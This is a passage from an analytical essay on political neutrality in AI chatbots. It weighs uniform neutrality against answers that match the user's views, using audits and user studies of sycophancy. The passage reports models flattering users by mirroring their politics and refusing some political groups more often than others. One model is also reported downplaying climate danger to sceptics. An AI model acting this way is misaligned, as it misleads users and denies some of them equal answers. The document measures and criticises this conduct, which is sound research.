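Competition between systems could limit it too. Readers can choose between newspapers even though no newspaper adjusts to its readers, and people could likewise choose between uniform systems with different leans. But most current systems lean the same way, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge. Until that changes, the argument against a single outlook has some force, although a balanced shared answer would address it just as well as matching does.

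Matching also does not entirely remove the developer's outlook, because someone has to decide what a "conservative" answer contains. A developer who knows few conservatives may produce a caricature, and conservatives would then get answers that reflect how liberals see them.

The remaining argument is that a reflective system serves every side equally. The most attractive version of this idea is Stray's description of professional mediators, who aim for "multi-partiality", which means favouring everyone equally and taking each party's account of the dispute seriously. He bases fairness on the equal dignity of people, without assuming that their views have equal merit. But a mediator normally works with all the parties towards a settlement they can share, whereas the users of a reflective system never meet. Stray's own standard, maximum equal approval, therefore asks for one answer that both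 sides consider fair.

### Lawyers as neutral partisans

The lawyer's role is a closer model for equal service. Legal ethicists call the traditional view of that role "neutral partisanship," meaning that a lawyer argues as hard as the law allows for her client without judging whether the client deserves to win. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct state that representing a client does not amount to endorsing the client's political or moral views. On this model, a reflective system would be fair because it works equally hard for liberals and conservatives, even though each answer is one-sided.

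Lawyers in a trial can be one-sided because each has a reason to expose the other's omissions, and a judge with no stake in the case hears both before deciding. But a user who asks a reflective system about gun control may hear only the case for her own side, because the system presents the opposing case to other users.

Legal ethics addresses this situation in its rule for ex parte proceedings, where the judge hears only one party, as in an urgent request for a court order. Model Rule 3.3 requires the lawyer to tell the judge all the material facts she knows that would help the judge reach an informed decision, including facts that hurt her client. If a reflective system followed this rule, its answer to a conservative user could argue against stricter gun laws but would also have to include the best evidence that such laws save lives. The neutral partisan's own code would therefore forbid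 matching that leaves out inconvenient facts.

Another difference is that a lawyer argues the client's side to someone else, while a reflective system argues the user's side to the user, who is both client and judge. When clients ask their lawyer a question, such as whether they are likely to win, Model Rule 2.1 requires candid advice based on independent judgement. A lawyer who told every client that their case was excellent would be failing at her job. Most political questions to a chatbot are much more like this request for advice than like a trial, because the user is trying to find something out, such as whether stricter gun laws reduce murders.

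Neutral partisanship works better when the user wants to persuade others. A campaigner may ask for help with a leaflet against a handgun ban, or a student may need a speech for a debate. The audience knows it is hearing one side, and opponents can answer it. In these cases a system should help liberals and conservatives with equal skill, as a law firm might represent landlords one week and tenants the next. The system does not need to know the user's politics to do this, because the request specifies the side. A liberal student who has to argue against the ban should get the same help as a conservative. The lawyer's example therefore supports equal help with advocacy, which a uniformly neutral system can also give.

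### Cruel and false views

Equal service cannot mean making an equally convincing case for every view. Fisher and colleagues point out that the quality of available information may differ between political viewpoints, so a system that always gave equal coverage might have to use worse sources for one side. As in the choice facing Patten's philanthropist, a system can put the same effort into each side, looking for its best evidence and stating it clearly, without trying to make the results equally persuasive. Lawyers similarly owe all their clients diligence but may not lie to the court or bring claims with no serious basis.

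Some readers will think equal effort is too little. Patten considers the objection that evenhandedness merely ratifies existing inequalities, which is a version of the argument that staying out favours the stronger side. He answers that requiring equal success would have absurd results, because the authority with the open field would have to keep helping cricket until it did as well as softball. This is convincing for sports and for arguments that are weak on their merits, but less so when a group's case looks weak because few people have had the money or education to write it down. A system that searches harder for such a group's arguments is correcting for a gap in its training text, which is compatible with equal effort if the aim is to find each side's best case.

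Factual errors are easier to handle than cruel views, because evidence alone cannot refute a value. On settled questions, a system can explain why some people hold a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, without arguing for it. Stray does not rule out presenting the case for a flat earth, but he notes that constantly hedging the well-supported fact that the earth is round would be tiresome.

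Rawls holds that political justification has to accommodate only reasonable views. Reasonable citizens are willing to offer each other fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them, even when this goes against their own interests, provided that others do too. A reasonable doctrine accepts constitutional democracy. Anyone who proposes a law on a fundamental question must think it at least reasonable for others to accept it as free and equal citizens. Rawls gives slavery and denying women the vote as examples that fail this test. Patten sets a similar limit for a different reason. He thinks neutrality exists to give people a fair chance to live by their own values, so the state doesn't owe neutrality to views that would deny others that chance.

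Under this limit, a reflective system would no longer match a user who wants to take the vote away from women. To enforce the limit, a developer would need to judge individual positions, which a single left–right score does not record. Cutting off both ends of the scale would not work, because someone who wants to abolish income tax may be far from the centre and still accept everybody's equal rights, while someone with moderate views on taxes may want to ban a minority religion.

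Views that are reasonable in Rawls's sense can also be false. A person who denies that the climate is warming may be willing to live with others on fair terms, so Rawls's test would not exclude that belief. A developer who relied on this test would still need a separate rule for settled questions of fact.

Uniform neutrality also needs the limit if the shared answer presents several views, because someone has to choose which ones. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people. A popular proposal to ban a minority religion would meet his criterion but not Rawls's, while a generous but obscure theory of taxation might meet only Rawls's. Stray's criterion is better for describing public debate, because a user who wants to understand an election needs to know what a large movement believes, even if those beliefs are ugly. Rawls's is better when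 a system argues for a view in its own voice, as a reflective one does.

However, people applying Rawls's test can easily mistake a view they strongly oppose for an unreasonable one, and Rawls came close to doing so himself. In a footnote to *Political Liberalism*, he suggested that any doctrine that would deny women a qualified right to abortion in the first three months of pregnancy was to that extent unreasonable. He later explained that the footnote expressed his opinion and was not meant as an argument. If a developer had built the footnote's position into a reflective system, the system would have matched supporters of abortion rights and refused to match many of their opponents. A safer rule would exclude only views that deny some people basic rights that the other side agrees they have. This rule would exclude neither side of the abortion dispute, because both accept that women and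 born children have rights and their disagreement is about the fetus.

A system can exclude a view from matching and still discuss it. In a note to the essay on public reason, Rawls says the principles of justice determine how far a society should tolerate unreasonable doctrines, and those principles include freedom of speech. Stray warns that shutting people with repugnant opinions out of democratic processes risks a collapse into "brute power politics". The man who wants to take the vote away from women is still entitled to accurate information about where to vote and a civil explanation of the arguments against his view. If he asks what opponents of women's suffrage believed and why, the system should answer as accurately as it would for anyone else.

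## How to test a system against each standard

Both standards concern how a system's answers change with the user, so one experiment can test a system against either. An auditor asks the system the same question on behalf of invented users who differ only in their politics, then measures how much the answers change. Timoneda's September 2026 audit is the most complete experiment of this kind, and other auditors could reuse its design.

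### The procedure

The auditor first fixes the exact wording of the question, because a change of terms alone can change the answer. On abortion, Timoneda asked "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The follow-ups were also the same for everyone and didn't hint at which answer the user wanted.

Next, the auditor randomly assigns each conversation a user identity. Timoneda wrote scripts for five users on abortion, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, with an undecided user in the middle. Each script has seven messages, starting with "Hi chat" and ending with thanks, and the user's views come out gradually in between. In a sixth condition, the conversation opens with the test question, which measures the system's baseline lean. The auditor should also check that the system detected the user's politics, since a system that missed them would look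 uniformly neutral by accident. Timoneda asked each system to place the user on a political scale.

The auditor then repeats every conversation, because the answers are partly random. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and identity, which is enough to find large differences but not to rule out small ones. Suppose a system refuses both liberals and conservatives half the time. With 50 conversations per group, the margin of error on the difference between their refusal rates is about 20 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points would take about 770 conversations per group. A developer therefore needs a much larger sample to show that a system is uniformly neutral than a critic needs to show a large gap.

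Scoring has two stages because whether a system answers and what it answers are separate outcomes. In Timoneda's audit, two language models first classified each answer by whether it took a position. An answer that set out both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal, so the audit counts a system that practises reasonable pluralism as refusing. "I think both sides have real merit" counted as a position. The models then scored each position from 0 to 10. On abortion, 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases.

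The judges were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which were also two of the systems under test. They agreed on 94 percent of the classifications, and the main results hold with either judge alone. The check against human judgement is more limited. Timoneda hand-scored answers from a pilot with an earlier GPT release, and on the 145 answers that the models also scored, the two sets of scores correlate at 0.74.

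Judges also need to see the question. These two saw only the answers, and when a system was asked whether Nazism was evil and replied "Yes", one judge often gave it a 5 and the other a 0. Timoneda had to rescore such replies as 10.

The last step is to compute the mirroring slope. Timoneda numbered the five users from −2 to 2, so the slope is the number of points the answer moves for each step between users. Four steps separate the most extreme users and ten points separate the ends of the answer scale, so full mirroring is 10 / 4 = 2.5 points per step. GPT-5.5's answers on Catalan independence make a convenient example. From strongly unionist to strongly pro-independence users, they averaged 2.80, 3.09, 5.65, 6.40 and 6.95. With about equal numbers of answers in each group, the slope is

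(−2 × 2.80 − 1 × 3.09 + 0 × 5.65 + 1 × 6.40 + 2 × 6.95) / 10 = 1.16

where the 10 is the sum of the squares of the user numbers. Dividing 1.16 by 2.5 gives 46 percent of full mirroring, or a slope of 0.46 when users and answers share one scale. This conversion assumes that the five users sit at 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, which is only roughly true. The moderately liberal user on abortion wants it to be legal with clear limits, which might be a 6 or 7 on the answer scale.

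A second slope, for refusals, shows whether the system refuses some users more often than others. Uniform neutrality requires both slopes to be zero. Reflective neutrality requires a stance slope of 2.5, an average answer of 5 for the undecided user, and no refusals.

An auditor should look at the result for each type of user as well as the two slopes, because a slope only detects a steady rise or fall from one end of the range of users to the other. For example, Grok 4.3's refusal slope on abortion was zero, but with GPT-5.5 as the only judge, the model took a position in 33 percent of its answers to moderately conservative users and 7 percent of its answers to undecided ones.

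### Why an average misleads

Many audits of political bias report a single average position, which a uniform system and a reflective one can share. Timoneda points out that a system that refuses everyone can share it too. In this example, refusals count as 5, a common choice on the grounds that a refusal takes no side:

| System | Strongly conservative user | Moderately conservative | Undecided | Moderately liberal | Strongly liberal | Average | Slope |
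|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gives everyone a middle answer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Mirrors each user | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

The slope distinguishes the mirroring system from the other two. Those two are both uniformly neutral, and only the refusal rate distinguishes the one that answers users from the one that doesn't.

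Averages can also hide a change between versions. Timoneda ran the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026 and on Grok 4.3 in July. Among the answers that took a position, the average score for strongly liberal users fell from 9.2 to 4.4. Grok 4.3 had largely stopped accommodating liberals while continuing to accommodate conservatives. Yet the overall average, with refusals counted as 5, fell only from 5.10 to 4.72.

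### Six systems on five topics

Timoneda's main experiment consisted of 7,500 conversations with six systems. Three were commercial: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. The others were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2 and Google's Gemma 4. The conversations covered five topics. Abortion and Catalan independence were contested, climate change and Nazism were settled, and pineapple on pizza was a control with nothing at stake.

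The table shows each slope as a share of full mirroring, with the number of answers it is based on in brackets. The pizza topic had only three types of user, so full mirroring there is 5 points per step. The pizza figures cover only the first question.

| System | Abortion | Catalan independence | Climate change | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 32% (649) | 46% (737) | 0% (747) | 51% (150) |
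| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% (65) | 20% (10) | 1% (750) | 38% (126) |
| Grok 4.3 | 29% (122) | 18% (212) | 22% (644) | 87% (139) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61% (178) | 90% (510) | 1% (700) | 67% (143) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 17% (135) | 50% (164) | 0% (591) | 34% (52) |
| Gemma 4 | No answers | No answers | 8% (444) | 76% (121) |

On abortion, GPT-5.5 refused only 7 percent of the time, so its slope of 0.79, about a third of full mirroring, is the most reliable. Its answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones, compared with 6.8 with no information about the user. Strong liberals got an answer within 2 points of their own position, while strong conservatives got a compromise almost 5 points from theirs.

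The other systems refused most of the time. DeepSeek refused 76 percent of the time, and its answers averaged 0.1 for strong conservatives and 8.2 for strong liberals. Grok refused 85 percent of the time, and its answers averaged 0.1 for strong conservatives and about 4 for strong liberals. Mistral refused 78 percent of the time and leaned liberal with everyone, from 6.7 for strong conservatives to 8.4 for strong liberals. Gemma refused every question.

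Claude refused 92 percent of the time, but it took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strong conservatives and 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. Its slope was calculated from the 65 answers that took a position, 48 of which went to strong conservatives. Scoring refusals as 5 lowers the slope from 0.30 to 0.02, which hides the unequal treatment.

When a system answers one group more often, the extra answers can distort the comparison between groups. DeepSeek took a position in 26 percent of its answers to strong liberals and 16 percent of those to strong conservatives. Timoneda tested for this distortion by discarding the surplus from the liberal group, first from the top of the scale and then from the bottom. The gap between the groups stayed between 7.8 and 8.4 points, so DeepSeek's mirroring does not come from a difference in who got answers. (The method assumes that moving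 a user from one identity to the other can add answers but never remove them.) For Claude, the same check gives a gap anywhere from −0.4 to 4.6 points, so its slope is almost no evidence either way. The evidence that Claude treats users differently comes from its refusals.

Refusing the test question also doesn't undo what a system said earlier. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda scored the replies to the four opinions each user stated before that question. By the last statement, the slopes for DeepSeek and Mistral were 1.08 and 1.02, or about 40 percent of full mirroring. So these systems had already agreed with many of the users they later refused to answer directly. Claude's replies to the strong conservative's last statement all argued for exceptions to the total ban this user wanted, even though their average score of 3 looks like agreement.

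On Catalan independence, DeepSeek came closer to fully mirroring its users than any system did on abortion. Its answers averaged 1.7, 2.0, 4.0, 8.4 and 9.8 for users ranging from strongly unionist to strongly pro-independence. It took a position only 19 percent of the time at first but at least 95 percent of the time once the user pressed, so an auditor who asked just once would have recorded that it mostly refuses. Grok took a position in 56 percent of its answers to strong unionists and 5 percent of its answers to strong supporters of independence. Claude's 20 percent is based on ten answers, which is too few to use.

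On climate change, a score of 10 means the answer said that warming is mainly caused by humans and is a serious threat. GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave strong sceptics and strong believers almost the same answer, averaging at least 9.8 for both. Gemma's answers also followed the scientific consensus, but it refused to answer sceptics about half the time. Grok averaged 9.6 when it had no information about the user and 6.8 for strong sceptics. Most of its answers to sceptics accepted that humans cause climate change but played down the danger, and about a quarter fully agreed with the sceptic.

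A supplementary test on vaccine safety, scored only by GPT-5.5, showed the same pattern. Grok's answers averaged 5.2 for strongly sceptical users and 3.7 for moderately sceptical ones, and Gemma refused to answer strongly sceptical users 47 percent of the time. All six systems condemned Nazism about as firmly to a user who thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly as to a neutral one, with each system's averages for the two users differing by less than 0.3 points.

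On pizza, the control topic, every system moved towards the user's taste. Timoneda concludes that the systems hold back on politics because of a policy, not because they are unable to adapt. The result does show that they can adapt, but agreeing with someone about pizza is also ordinary politeness, so the control can't show that a developer deliberately suppressed the same behaviour on abortion.

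The evidence that Grok adjusted its answers on gun control for users who had discussed only abortion is weaker than these results. Grok answered a plain "Yes" to free access to guns in 35 percent of its answers to strong opponents of abortion and never to supporters of legal abortion. But the slope is not significant when Claude is the only judge, because Claude scored a plain "Yes" and a plain "No" alike. Grok had also just been asked to rate the user's politics, which may have prompted it to connect the two issues.

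### Party labels and lopsided shifts

Timoneda's users revealed their opinions over several messages. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) revealed the user's politics in a single sentence. They collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, mostly to multiple-choice survey questions. Some prompts began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", others used "progressive Democrat", and others had no introduction.

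The main comparison covers 500 questions on which American Democrats and Republicans differ most. For each one, Törnberg and Schimmel checked which party's supporters the model's answer was closer to:

| Introduction | Share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| None | 70–77% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative introduction lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points across the six models, bringing it below half in all of them. The progressive introduction raised it by only 10 to 17 points. On a finer measure that accounts for how far apart the answers are, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left.

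The models' starting point explains this difference better than an eagerness to please only conservatives does. Models that already agree with Democrats on most questions have little room to move left. Suppose a model is closer to Democrats on 75 percent of questions. If a progressive introduction raises this to 90 percent, the model has moved 15 of the 25 points available. If a conservative introduction lowers it to 30 percent, the model has moved 45 of 75. The second shift is three times as large, but both cover 60 percent of the available distance.

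Törnberg and Schimmel support this ceiling explanation by comparing models. Those that leaned further left without an introduction moved further right for conservatives (a correlation of 0.80) and less far left for progressives. But with only six models, a correlation that strong would appear by chance slightly more than one time in twenty. The abortion results also suggest that the eightfold figure isn't a general property of chatbots. GPT-5.5 moved about 1.6 points from its baseline for strong liberals and 2.0 for strong conservatives. Its baseline left 3.2 points of room on the liberal side and 6.8 on the conservative side, so it moved further for liberals relative to the room it had.

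A model could also take the introduction "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the effect. But they also asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear, and even without an introduction the models named the Democratic option 75 percent of the time. They named it 87 percent of the time for the progressive user and 19 percent for the conservative. When the models described the person asking a question with no introduction, 94 percent of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure, usually because of the multiple-choice format.

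An auditor therefore can't assume that a model has no particular user in mind when a prompt lacks metadata, but can check the baseline by comparing it with several nonpartisan users. Törnberg and Schimmel tried an ordinary American, a civics student and a retiree. On the 30 most partisan questions, these introductions moved the answers less than a tenth as much as the conservative introduction did. The baseline is slightly uncertain, but not enough to change the main result.

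Most of the questions allowed only a choice among fixed options, so the experiment provides little evidence about refusals. A system such as Gemma 4, which refused to answer anyone on abortion when it could, might appear to reflect each user's views if it had to choose one of the options.

### Identity, opinion and wording

The two experiments reveal the user's politics in different ways, and a model can be sensitive to one but not the other. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* separated their effects. It gave 13 models short news stories on 450 policy dilemmas and asked for commentary. Some prompts added a profile of the user as a member of a political group, such as "Committed Conservatives", some added a passage in which the user argued for one side, and the rest had both or neither. Three language models scored the commentary from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

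Every model moved towards the politics that the group profile implied, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The table shows the gap between each model's rightward and leftward shifts for five of the models:

| Model | Gap from group identity | Gap from stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 14.4 | Small |
| Qwen3-32B | Not among the extremes | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
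| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi's negative number means it moved away from the opinion the user expressed. Across all 13 models, those more sensitive to identity tended to be less sensitive to opinion (a rank correlation of −0.76). A test that used only stated opinions would have missed how strongly Kimi responds to identity labels, so an auditor needs to test both.

When a prompt contained both the user's identity and an opinion, the combined shift was close to the larger of the two separate shifts and well below their sum. When a Committed Conservative argued for a left-wing policy, Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B both moved almost 7 points to the right. The judges agreed less about these answers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the direction is a serious problem for reflective neutrality because a system that matches its users should follow the view they state, and these models instead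 followed a stereotype of the users' group.

Shifts caused by identity are also harder to notice. The judges found that 9 percent of answers left out one side's facts or arguments when the system was given no information about the user, compared with 20 percent when it was given a group identity and 28 percent when it was given a stated opinion. A user who has said nothing about an issue may get a slanted answer that looks fairly balanced, and has little reason to suspect that the profile caused the slant.

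POLI-SHIFT, a test set by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, covers two more influences on a model's answers, both of which come from the question itself. They asked ten models questions about ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. In one part, they changed only the contested terms in each question, and the answers differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Open-weight models switched sides in 16.9 percent of question pairs, and commercial models in 4.2 percent.

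Another part of the study added an assumption to the questions. For example, one version of a question about immigration might mention pressure on public services, while the other mentioned contributions to economic growth. Answers to the two versions differed by 1.14 points on average. This figure is harder to interpret because the versions were separate questions making different claims, and a model may simply have agreed with each claim.

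Only the third part tests uniform neutrality, because it keeps the question fixed and adds a short biography of the user. Stated ideology had by far the largest effect, while race, gender, age and education had very little. The gap between the answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. If the two users wanted answers at opposite ends of the five-point scale, full mirroring would produce a gap of 4 points, so these gaps are 15 to 37 percent of full mirroring.

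Macmillan-Scott and colleagues left Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite out of this comparison because only 59 percent of its answers were usable. It failed to answer conservative users more often than liberal ones. Leaving it out makes sense for measuring stance, but a difference in refusals between liberal and conservative users itself violates uniform neutrality.

The pattern also appears outside English-speaking countries. *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) describes a Brazilian experiment in which all 21 models moved towards the user's politics. The models shifted more on public safety and the economy than on corruption and democratic institutions.

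All these experiments supplied the user's politics within a single conversation or prompt. Only a small study of GPT-4o, *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether views stored in ChatGPT's memory affect later conversations. Repeating four statements ten times left nothing in memory, and ChatGPT saved the user's support for abortion rights only after eight messages of discussion. In new conversations about other subjects, ChatGPT then mentioned "economy" and "local" more often to the Republican user, and "democracy" and "global" more often to the Democrat. The study can show that memory affects answers but not by how much, because it used only eight questions and did not score stance numerically. An auditor of a consumer product should also run the full procedure through its memory feature.

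### What the developers' own tests measure

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for political bias, but neither test changes who is asking.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from the aim that ChatGPT should have no political bias. The test uses about 500 prompts, written in five variants with different slants, and grades each answer for signs of bias. According to MediaPost, the most common faults were presenting a political view as the model's own, covering only one side where several deserved space, and amplifying the user's emotional language. The test measures whether a model stays balanced when a question is loaded. Loaded wording suggests the user's politics, so the test can detect some mirroring. But the question changes along with that signal, so the test can't show whether two people who ask the same question get the same answer.

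Anthropic gives a model pairs of prompts that approach one topic from opposing political sides. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), it scores how well the model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses. This tests topic symmetry, not uniform neutrality, since a single user could send both prompts.

The paired test also has to account for refusals. In *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic checked its own grader by having GPT-5 grade 250 of the prompts, and the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 had sometimes called a pair even-handed when one reply was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user asked, which is the same mistake as counting a refusal as a 5.

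Both companies could test for uniform neutrality with their existing prompts, by varying a stored political identity as Eloundou and colleagues varied stored names.

### Which standard the systems met

No system in Timoneda's audit met either standard on every topic. GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral came very close to uniform neutrality on climate change, and all six systems did on Nazism. Gemma also treated everyone alike when it refused every direct question about abortion, although its earlier replies had leaned towards strongly liberal users. Claude was close to uniform on Catalan independence, where it refused nearly everybody, but not on abortion, where it answered strong conservatives far more often than other users.

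DeepSeek came closest to reflective neutrality on Catalan independence, where it reached 90 percent of full mirroring but refused to answer about a third of the time. GPT-5.5 was the only system that usually answered on abortion, and its partial mirroring would satisfy supporters of neither standard. Its answers depended too much on the user to be uniform, but strong conservatives still got answers nearly 5 points from their own views.

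These results apply only to the versions tested, and developers have since released newer models. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested two of these. GPT-6 Luna's answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.68 points on the five-point scale, and Claude Haiku 5.5's differed by 0.61 points. Neither model was uniformly neutral in that test or close to full mirroring. The auditor has to run the procedure again for any other new model, because Grok's treatment of liberals changed within five months.

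## What each standard does for users and public debate

Audits such as Timoneda's show what AI systems write, but the case for each standard also depends on how people react. Supporters of reflective neutrality assume that people want answers that fit their views, and opponents worry that such answers will harden those views. Critics of uniform neutrality worry that one slanted answer could push millions of people in the same direction. Researchers have tested these claims in experiments, most of them on Americans and most lasting only a few minutes.

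### Do people want answers that match their views?

The largest test comes from Stray's 2026 study, which also gives an exact form to his standard, maximum equal approval. Let s₁(x, y) be the average approval that people on one side of a dispute give to answer y when the question is x, and let s₂(x, y) be the average approval from the other side. An answer belongs to the Pareto frontier, P(x), if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The standard selects the answer on the frontier with the smallest imbalance:

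y* = arg min f(s₁(x, y), s₂(x, y)), for y in P(x)

Here f measures the imbalance, for instance as |s₁ − s₂|, and "arg min" means the answer that makes f smallest. In theory it doesn't matter whether f uses a difference or a ratio. If answers can vary smoothly, and each side has some answer that it likes more than its opponents do, the frontier contains exactly one point where approval is equal. In practice a developer can test only a limited number of answers and settles for the most balanced of the good ones.

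Stray and his coauthors chose 20 American issues that turn on values, such as abortion and gun control, and took ten questions about each from Reddit, ranging from neutral to heated. Every question got eight short answers. Five were the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. GPT also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer with one paragraph per side. The 7,434 participants each stated a position on four issues, read one answer on each, and rated how far they approved of it. The scores run from 0 to 1, and these are some of the averages over all 20 issues:

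| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

The gap between the two sides' approval was as small for Grok's default answers as for the balanced ones, but both sides liked Grok's answers less. This is why the definition also requires an answer to be on the frontier. When Stray compared the answers issue by issue, the balanced one came closest to maximum equal approval on 60 percent of issues, and no other type did so on more than 15 percent.

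People slightly preferred answers that took their own side. When they got the balanced answer instead, approval fell from 0.74 to 0.68 among conservatives and from 0.75 to 0.69 among liberals, a drop of about 8 percent for each group. Fairness ratings fell by at most 2 percent. Approval fell more on some issues, by 26 percent among conservatives on abortion and by 14 percent among liberals on moving money from the police to social services. Some participants objected to hearing the other side at all, including one who wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

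The same figures show how much a reflective system loses when it misjudges a user. Suppose it guesses a conservative's side correctly with probability p and otherwise argues for the liberal side. Her expected approval is

0.74p + 0.47(1 − p)

which exceeds the 0.68 for a balanced answer only if p is above 0.21 / 0.27, or about 78 percent. The figures for liberals give the same threshold. Neither model in the two-week student study described users' politics accurately that often, although some of the shortfall came from models that declined to guess. Party labels are not a safe shortcut either, because many of Stray's participants took the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others. Their views on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with where they stood on the main left–right axis. So if approval is the goal, matching makes sense for views that users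 have declared, and perhaps for abortion, where balance costs more, but guessing will often do worse than balance.

Stray's participants rated hypothetical answers to other people's questions and did not choose a chatbot to use over time. Those who approved of an answer were also more likely to say they would use that AI again, which is encouraging but only a stated intention.

Three political scientists, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, had already studied the related question of whether people see a slant in AI answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and asked Americans to judge the replies, as Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. Participants compared models head to head without knowing which was which. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) counts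 10,007 participants and 180,126 evaluations. On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. This agreement suggests that Republicans weren't just objecting to answers they disliked.

When the researchers told models to be neutral, participants found the answers less biased, better and more trustworthy. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. This fits Stray's finding that balance reduces approval only slightly, but perceived slant and approval are different measurements, and a refusal might have no visible slant and still please nobody. The two studies' results also differ for xAI. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's participants rated its models the second most left-leaning of any company's, while Grok's default answers in Stray's later study got almost equal approval from both sides. The studies tested different versions,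 so the models may have changed. Hall warns that people can perceive a factually correct answer as slanted, and that a neutral tone can favour the status quo.

Experiments in which people talk to chatbots seem at first to contradict this. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people and found that participants consistently preferred and chose to interact with chatbots that validated their political views. Participants also considered those chatbots unbiased and chatbots that disagreed with them highly biased. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, similarly found that people trusted and preferred sycophantic models when discussing personal conflicts.

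However, the alternative Rathje and colleagues offered was a chatbot told to challenge the user. People could prefer agreement to a challenge and still be nearly as happy with a balanced summary, which is what Stray tested. There also seems to be a limit to how much agreement people want. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot, which already tended to side with users, with a version prompted to do so more. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less likely to ask for it again, though that difference could be due to chance. Participants had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers carried out some of their choices.

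Most people will accept a balanced answer on most issues, but they dislike an assistant that argues against them. A developer therefore can't justify matching simply by saying that users demand it.

### Does matching harden opinions?

Rathje and colleagues' experiments are also the most direct evidence on whether agreement makes political views more extreme. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their views, another with a version instructed to question them, and a third with the ordinary model. A control group talked about cats and dogs. Everyone rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after the conversation. The second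 experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. If these are points on a scale from 0 to 100, two opponents who each talked to a validating chatbot would end up about 5 points further apart. That change is small but noticeable for a single short conversation, and it could fade within days or build up with use. The ordinary GPT-4o did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, so the result applies to systems deliberately set up to agree.

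In their third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some validating chatbots offered facts that supported the user, and others just expressed agreement. Challenging chatbots came in the same two versions. When the chatbots gave facts, validated users ended up with more extreme attitudes than challenged users. When the chatbots gave no facts, the two groups did not differ. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

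This result suggests that the selection of facts causes most of the hardening. A reflective system that matched only users' values, and gave everyone the same facts, might therefore keep much of the appeal of matching while hardening views less. The lack of a detected difference doesn't prove that agreement without facts is harmless, since a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that an agreeable chatbot can even bring people closer together. They gave 1,500 Americans ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that economists often study, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided straight away or talked to one of the two chatbots for about three minutes. To measure hardening, the researchers took the people who had leaned in opposite directions and compared how far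 apart their final choices were:

gap = average choice of those leaning up − average choice of those leaning down

This gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller after a conversation with a chatbot than without one. It should have been larger if chatbots harden opinions. Before publishing, Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 percent expected the gap to grow.

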